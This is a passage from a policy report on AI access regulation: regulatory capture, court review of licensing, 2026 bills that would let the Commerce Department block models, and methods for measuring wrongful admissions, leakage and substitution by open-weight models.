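The last failure is approving nearly everyone. A refused company can hire lawyers, complain to its senator and say how much money it lost, but a wrongly admitted one keeps quiet, and investigators may never trace the harm back to the approval. An official who wants to avoid complaints will therefore approve doubtful cases. Kessler's claim that the export control bureau, BIS, used to rubber-stamp licences is weak evidence of this, because he gave no refusal figures and new managers often blame their predecessors.

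### Telling capture from a shortage of staff

Some practices that look like capture have innocent explanations. Officials need discretion because they can't foresee every trick an applicant might use, and they have good reason to keep some tests secret. An overworked body may consult only the biggest companies because they have the data, and may send vague refusals because its staff don't have time to write better ones.

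An understaffed body should be slow with everyone and make mistakes in both directions, wrongly approving some applications and wrongly refusing others, whereas a captured body's mistakes should consistently favour the same people.

- Other applicants: 80 refused out of 800, or 10%
- Lobbying companies: 4 refused out of 200, or 2%

At a 10% refusal rate, the body would have refused about 20 of the lobbying companies. Chance alone would produce as few as four refusals less than one time in 10,000. But companies that can afford lobbyists can also afford people who write good applications. To check whether this explains the gap, a separate team could review a sample of the same applications with the names removed and decide them again. If the gap disappeared, the original reviewers were probably favouring companies by name, and if it remained, the lobbying companies probably did have better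 applications.

Internal records can also rule out a lack of analysts as the problem, for example if they show that a superior approved an application that analysts had recommended refusing. Reuters reported that the government held off listing more than 100 firms that officials had judged to be risks, which points to this kind of failure. BIS's decision to drop the licence conditions without consulting other departments is harder to classify, because nobody has shown who benefited.

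A body's secrecy is suspect if it withholds facts that would be useless to an attacker. The number of applicants it refused, for example, would usually not help one.

### Which safeguards have worked

Deadlines have the best record. The US pathogen programme, which once sent many inspection reports late, met its target every time from 2022 to 2024. But an official can meet a deadline by approving applications without reading them, so someone also has to check the decisions.

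Outside audits have had mixed results. The pathogen programme carried out all of GAO's recommendations, but the Commerce Department agreed that BIS needed a workforce plan and then stopped responding to GAO about it. An auditor with no power over the body it audits depends on that body's managers, or on Congress, to act.

Private auditors depend on the developers that pay them, and this weakness will soon matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, is meant to reduce this dependence by having the government license auditors, check that they are independent of the industry and revoke the licences of those that passed unsafe models. But the bill would also protect licensed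 auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Published criteria seem to help applicants more than they restrain officials. Israel's control lists, for example, covered products, not buyers. RUSI prefers the EU's approach to the secret threshold in the American order. In the EU, a published law sets out when the AI Office can demand information or access to a model, but RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

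Written reasons are hard to assess separately, because they are most useful when somebody can overturn the decision. The appeals in the pathogen programme may have failed because the decisions were right or because the appeals process was a formality.

An expiry date forces officials to decide again whether to keep a measure, but they may simply renew it. BIS set an end date for its suspension of the Affiliates Rule and then extended the suspension. An expiry date can also end a useful measure, as when the law protecting companies that share information about software flaws lapsed in 2025.

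None of the seven cases shows whether rules on staff moves to industry are effective, but there is evidence that they address a real problem. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. US law already bars federal officials from handling matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, but an examiner can favour a possible employer long before any negotiation. A long ban on taking industry jobs would cover more cases, but it would deter AI specialists who would otherwise join a government institute for a couple of years and then return to industry.

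Lawsuits have been better at uncovering documents than at reversing licensing decisions. WhatsApp's lawsuit exposed how NSO ran Pegasus, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced the index of White House messages about trusted partners. But Israeli judges twice declined to revoke NSO's licence.

### What US courts can review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's licensing decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in federal court. A company can appeal a licence refusal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The current Under Secretary, Kessler, reportedly reviews many applications personally, so he might hear an appeal against a decision he helped make.

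After that, a company can still argue in court that BIS lacked legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the June order, argued that BIS lacked authority. A court considering that argument would decide whether the Commerce Department could issue such an order at all, not whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify one, which was the question Anthropic most wanted an independent person to answer.

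The main constitutional objection to licensing AI models is that it restricts free speech. In the 1990s the US government required Daniel Bernstein to get an arms export licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a district court agreed with him that the program was speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which instructs a machine instead of informing a reader. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled.

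Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but not its weights. On this view, the government could more easily stop a developer from releasing weights than stop a researcher from publishing a paper on how to train them. To suppress the paper, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

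Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the licensing of models more leniently, as an administrative system with procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court required such safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and carry the burden of proof there. If judges applied the same standard to AI, a licensing system with prompt court review would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one without it. Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle, because an agency needs clear authority from Congress and its rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

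### Who could block a model under the 2026 bills

Four proposals circulating in Congress in late 2026 would give the Commerce Department a role in stopping dangerous models. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The table's other entries come from Hashim and colleagues and from Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Neither article describes appeals under the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts, so their appeals cells are blank.

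| Proposal | Who can block a model | When | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Before release | |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce proves its case | Argues before the judge decides |

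The FRONTIER Act sets out the procedure in most detail. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding. The order would then follow this timetable:

1. It takes effect when the developer receives it.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
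3. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to show the developer the information it relied on, and it carries the burden of proof.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but needs a new written finding each time.

Courts could not review an order until it was final, except to hear claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before a judge could examine the evidence. But the department would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order, describe what would end it and send a copy to Congress within three days. In June, Anthropic got neither written findings nor clear conditions for lifting the controls.

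The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid the procedure by citing another ground, such as foreign espionage, so the bill would protect against improvised orders less than it appears to. Lutnick gave no reason in his June letter.

An order under the bill could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could again bar foreigners. Only the developer would have a right to the hearing, so a French engineer who lost access would depend on the developer to contest the order.

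Hashim reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge to block a model, and the judge would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state law.

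Stigler would expect a company to draft limits on its own regulator. The draft doesn't yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Congress hasn't adopted it and policy hasn't shifted. Anthropic may be acting partly out of self-interest, but it also has an honest reason to want a judge involved, because it lost two models on what it says was verbal evidence.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow or hostile regulator could therefore block a release by doing nothing, and the developer might have no decision to appeal. A licensing system like this needs a firm deadline for decisions more than the other proposals do.

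The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it would depend less on auditors that developers pay. It would let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If the safety standards are among those measures, the Secretary could begin halting models about a year and a half before the standards that should guide those decisions exist.

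Whether to block first or wait for a judge depends on which mistake costs more. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the daily harm of leaving a dangerous model available, and C the daily cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking first is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is $190 million and C is $10 million, blocking first makes sense when the model has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for letting the Secretary act before a court does. But an official who wants to punish a company can claim that the probability is high, and each day without review makes that abuse easier. A law could allow an immediate block and require a judge to confirm it within, say, ten days. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows an immediate block but can delay the judge's review for 45 days, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval but leaves the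 model available until the judge rules.

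## What evidence would show whether exclusion works

The bills in Congress would let officials keep people away from dangerous models, but there is little evidence of how often exclusion succeeds. None of the governing bodies in the seven cases appears to publish how many barred people it lets in or how many eligible people it turns away. They mostly publish counts of their own actions, such as licences processed, penalties imposed and people refused.

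These counts are poor measures of success. A body that refuses 500 applicants may have stopped 500 barred people or turned away 500 honest ones, and the count leaves out any barred people it approved. Fines have the same problem. BIS penalties rose about twentyfold in 2025, which could mean that the bureau caught a larger share of violations, that companies committed more of them, or that a few large cases happened to finish that year.

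### Six quantities

| Quantity | What to calculate | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful admission | Share of barred applicants who get in | Covert applications |
| Wrongful exclusion | Share of eligible applicants refused | Independent second review of a sample |
| Leakage | Share of approved users whose access reaches barred people or serves barred purposes | Random audits, attempts to buy access |
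| Delay | Days to a decision, including for the slowest tenth | The body's own records |
| Cost per decision | Full cost, including work by applicants and employers, divided by decisions | Accounts and surveys |
| Ability lost | What barred people could do with the tool, minus what they can do with the best substitute | The same tasks on both |

An enforcement body can make its rate of wrongful admissions look low by dividing by all users instead of by barred applicants. If it admits five of 100 barred applicants and almost 100,000 eligible ones, it has let in 5% of the people it was supposed to stop, but it could truthfully report that only one user in 20,000 is barred.

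A body can also do well on one measure and achieve little overall. Suppose it refuses 95% of barred applicants, 80% of those it refuses fail to get access through a leak, and those 80% lose 40% of the ability the tool would have given them. The regime then removes this much of the ability that barred applicants wanted:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 = about 30%

Refusing 99% of barred applicants would raise the result only to 32%. A new open-weight model that cut the loss of ability from 40% to 5% would lower the result to about 4%, however good the vetting was. The formula is crude, because ability doesn't fit on a single scale and some barred people never apply, but it shows why a body should measure substitutes before it spends more on interviews.

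### Covert applications

The most direct way to measure wrongful admissions is to send in applicants who should be rejected. GAO has tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) this way several times. The NRC and state regulators license radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use but that a terrorist could spread with a "dirty bomb".

In 2007 GAO's investigators obtained a valid licence for a shell company, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). In a later test, published in 2016, they applied for licences for three fictitious companies and got one. They then placed orders that could have brought them twice the material the licence allowed. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed in reply that GAO had succeeded in only one case.

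For the 2022 report, GAO tested the sellers instead of the licensing staff by trying to order radioactive material with forged licences. Two orders succeeded and a third failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO refused the deliveries, so the material stayed under the control of the sellers and shippers. The NRC replied that the public had never been in danger, reminded sellers to verify licences, and pointed to a planned change in its rules. GAO noted that the NRC had not yet carried out any of the recommendations GAO made in 2016.

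These tests prove that someone could get in, but they are too small to show how often that would happen. One success in three attempts is consistent with a true admission rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

In a larger test, Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to buy fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from DNA companies. Esvelt writes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that this was "surprisingly easy", even from companies that check orders for hazardous sequences. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped multiple fragments, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. The customer was an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, which Genetic Literacy Project (2024) thinks should have raised suspicion. Only one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

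With 38 companies the uncertainty is much smaller. If they were typical of the industry, between 82% and 99% of such companies would have shipped. Members of the industry's screening consortium shipped about as often as other companies (12 of 13, compared with 24 of 25). Esvelt did not blame the companies alone, because many had been screening orders voluntarily.

EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a plan from an American engineering biology consortium, would vary both the customer and the product in its test orders, because an order that combines a suspicious customer with a dangerous product can't show which of the two a company overlooked. If companies stopped dangerous orders from strangers but filled the same orders for plausible laboratories, they would know to work on vetting customers.

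### How many attempts are enough

Suppose every covert applicant fails. If the true admission rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result is the one that gives it a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the true admission rate is below this value.

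| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True admission rate is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few attempts. Showing that fewer than 1% of barred applicants get in takes 300 attempts with no successes. If one of the 300 succeeds, the upper limit on that share rises to about 1.6%.

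A legislature should be careful about requiring a body to stop every tester. A body whose true admission rate is 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of stopping all 300 testers.

The rule also requires attempts that differ from one another. Sending 300 applications with the same cover story is closer to making one attempt, because a reviewer who sees through the story once will probably do so again. Reviewers must also be unable to tell a test from a real application. Most importantly, the testers must be as capable as the people the body most needs to stop, because 300 failed attempts by amateurs show only that amateurs rarely get in. GAO's investigators used only publicly available information and technology. A foreign intelligence service could apply through a real company with real employees, and would probably succeed more often.

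### Audits after approval

Covert applications don't reveal what approved users do later. Health data offers some evidence, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has approved more than 92,000 requests for data access since 2007. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found at least 63 incidents in government records over that period. In each, NIH released human genetic data improperly, or researchers used it for unapproved purposes or left it vulnerable to theft.

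That is about one incident for every 1,460 approvals, but the true rate is probably higher because NIH rarely looks for incidents. GAO found that NIH does not proactively audit specific security requirements, such as encryption, and may miss violations that researchers don't report. NIH officials told GAO that they review an institution when they have reason to suspect an incident, MeriTalk reports. Many of the known incidents were security failures rather than misuse by approved users. NIH recorded 40 violations between July 2018 and March 2024, including seven compromised servers and three failures to remove identifiers, according to The Stack.

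The best-documented misuse began in 2018. Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for genetic data on children in Philadelphia, saying he was studying differences in brain size between men and women. According to McIntire, he was working with people who wanted to compare the intelligence of races and expected NIH to refuse data for that purpose. One of them had called the stated topic "a sneaky way" to get the data. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

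In August 2019 the group published a paper on race and intelligence that used the Philadelphia data. The following month NIH ordered Pesta to stop and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, NIH approved his request for data on more than 11,000 children in another project, the ABCD Study. In 2021 it suspended him for three years, its most severe penalty until then, but his collaborators went on citing the ABCD data. The group has produced at least 16 papers with that data.

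Better vetting might not have caught the first application, which described an ordinary study. The second approval is much harder to excuse, because NIH already had the evidence. So an audit should check whether staff who approve requests can see open investigations.

NIH could detect this misuse because the group published its results. One collaborator, Emil Kirkegaard, had written in an email that data would still be useful for analyses they never published. Auditors who only compare published papers with declared purposes would miss such use.

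McIntire, citing The Guardian, notes that British authorities refused Kirkegaard and his European colleagues access to UK Biobank, the country's store of genetic data, because they were "not bona fide researchers". The Guardian's headline reported that a "race science" group said it had accessed sensitive British health data. If the group's claim is true, the refusal didn't keep the data from them, even though it would count as a success in a tally of refusals.

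NIH now requires ABCD users to complete training and pass a knowledge test, which does little to stop someone who understands the rules and intends to break them. A planned secure system looks more promising. ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* says some approved users will analyse data inside it, though a security review delayed its launch from spring to autumn 2026. If the system keeps logs, as the secure server for nuclear codes does, auditors could see what users do even when they publish nothing.

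Random audits would give a better estimate of misuse than waiting for complaints. If auditors thoroughly examined 300 randomly chosen approvals and found no misuse, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below 1%, which still allows for up to 920 cases among 92,000 approvals. A sample of 300 could therefore reveal widespread misuse, but confirming a rate as low as the reported one would take about 4,400 audits with no misuse found.

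Auditors should also count the research that access makes possible. The ABCD data has led to more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles, according to the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*. Much tighter rules might have prevented the 16 misleading papers, but also some of these articles.

### What excluded people can do anyway

Someone who can't get a restricted AI model will use the best one they can get. In July 2026 that seemed to be Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the company planned to let anyone download. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other interfaces, and Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that it came just behind both on a broad index of ability.

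British and American government testers found Kimi K3 much further behind the most capable US models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Whole attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 |

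An attacker who had to use Kimi K3 instead of the best US models would complete about 40% fewer steps in the first test and would entirely lose the ability measured in the last. Judging by general benchmarks, restricting the US models would have seemed almost pointless. A governing body therefore has to decide which tasks matter before it can judge how much exclusion achieves.

The testers called their results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, so failed attempts had no consequences, and a real attacker might not get ten tries. The testers also switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the versions available to the public. Kimi K3's safeguards, however, didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A refused applicant might therefore get more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from the public version of a stronger model.

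Another way to measure substitution is to find how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

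In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that by October the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, which scored between closed models from March and April. Because Epoch uses different tests, this lag of six to seven months doesn't show that the gap widened after July. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can handle.

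The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), covers general ability. It found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out in November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until a better open model appears.

| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
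|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best US open model | 177 days |

All these estimates suggest that restricting a model mainly delays the spread of its capabilities. In late September, about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its own researchers wrote that models with similar hacking abilities "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Epoch still scores GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview (160 against 165), so the restriction probably delayed that spread by about half a year.

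Fasano and colleagues report that approved defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The number they fixed before GLM-5.3 came out would better measure the benefit, because finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it.

Slow vetting shortens the head start that restricted access gives defenders. If an open model will catch up in 64 days and approval takes 62 days, the average for a BIS licence in 2025, defenders get a head start of two days. If approval takes two days, Anthropic's target for its lowest tier, they get 62 days.

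### A two-year study for a new body

The public body in the earlier example vets 20,000 applications a year for a hosted simulator of human populations. Before it opens, it should publish its admission criteria and arrange for outside testers who report to the legislature's auditor. Testers who worked for the head of the body would have a reason to find no problems.

1. During the first year, the testers send 300 covert applications, 100 each with a false employer, a hidden owner and a false purpose. If every attempt of one kind fails, the admission rate for that kind is below about 3%. Testers who get in report it and don't use the tool.
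2. Independent reviewers decide 400 refused applications again without knowing the original outcome. This gives the share of refusals that were mistakes to within about five percentage points. If a quarter of 2,000 refusals were mistakes, the body would have wrongly excluded 500 people, or just under 3% of eligible applicants. Staff also contact people who abandoned their applications, since no refusal records them.
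3. Auditors compare the logs of 300 randomly chosen users with their declared purposes. Other testers try to buy access from resellers and record the price. Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its service, so a market for access to a popular simulator seems likely.
4. Every three months, experts and novices attempt the same tasks with the restricted simulator and with the best public substitute. Kembery and colleagues recommend comparing users of different skill and resources. The tasks would have to be harmless, such as predicting the results of evacuation drills, and might be a poor guide to how well the simulator could help an attacker.
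5. In the second year, after the body has fixed the faults it found, testers send another 300 applications. The body randomly gives half of them a one-hour review and half a three-hour review. With 150 in each group, it could detect a fall in wrongful admissions from 20% to 8%, but probably not from 3% to 1%.

The first year's tests would cost $1.5 million to $2.7 million, less than a tenth of the body's $31 million budget. This assumes 20 hours to prepare each covert application, ten for each audit and six for each second review, which comes to about 11,400 hours, or between seven and eight people at $200,000 to $350,000 each. The quarterly comparisons would add to that, and preparing applications good enough to imitate an intelligence service would cost far more.

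Some results should lead the body to stop restricting the tool:

- The best substitute comes within 10% of the restricted simulator in two quarterly comparisons in a row.
- More than one in five covert applicants still get in during the second year, when the body has already had time and money to fix its faults.
- Testers can usually buy access at a price an ordinary barred user could pay, and the body can't close the resellers' accounts faster than new ones appear.
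- Approval typically takes longer than substitutes need to catch up, so that approved users get no head start.

If many refusals turn out to be mistakes, the body should first change its criteria, because wrongful exclusion is often easier to fix than leakage. It should stop restricting access if it can reduce those mistakes only by admitting most of the people it was meant to keep out.

The exact limits are matters of judgement. A legislature might accept a regime that admits one in five of the people it is meant to exclude from a tool that could kill thousands, if the other four would find no substitute. The legislature should set the limits before the study begins, because staff whose jobs depend on the regime can find a reason to continue it after almost any result.
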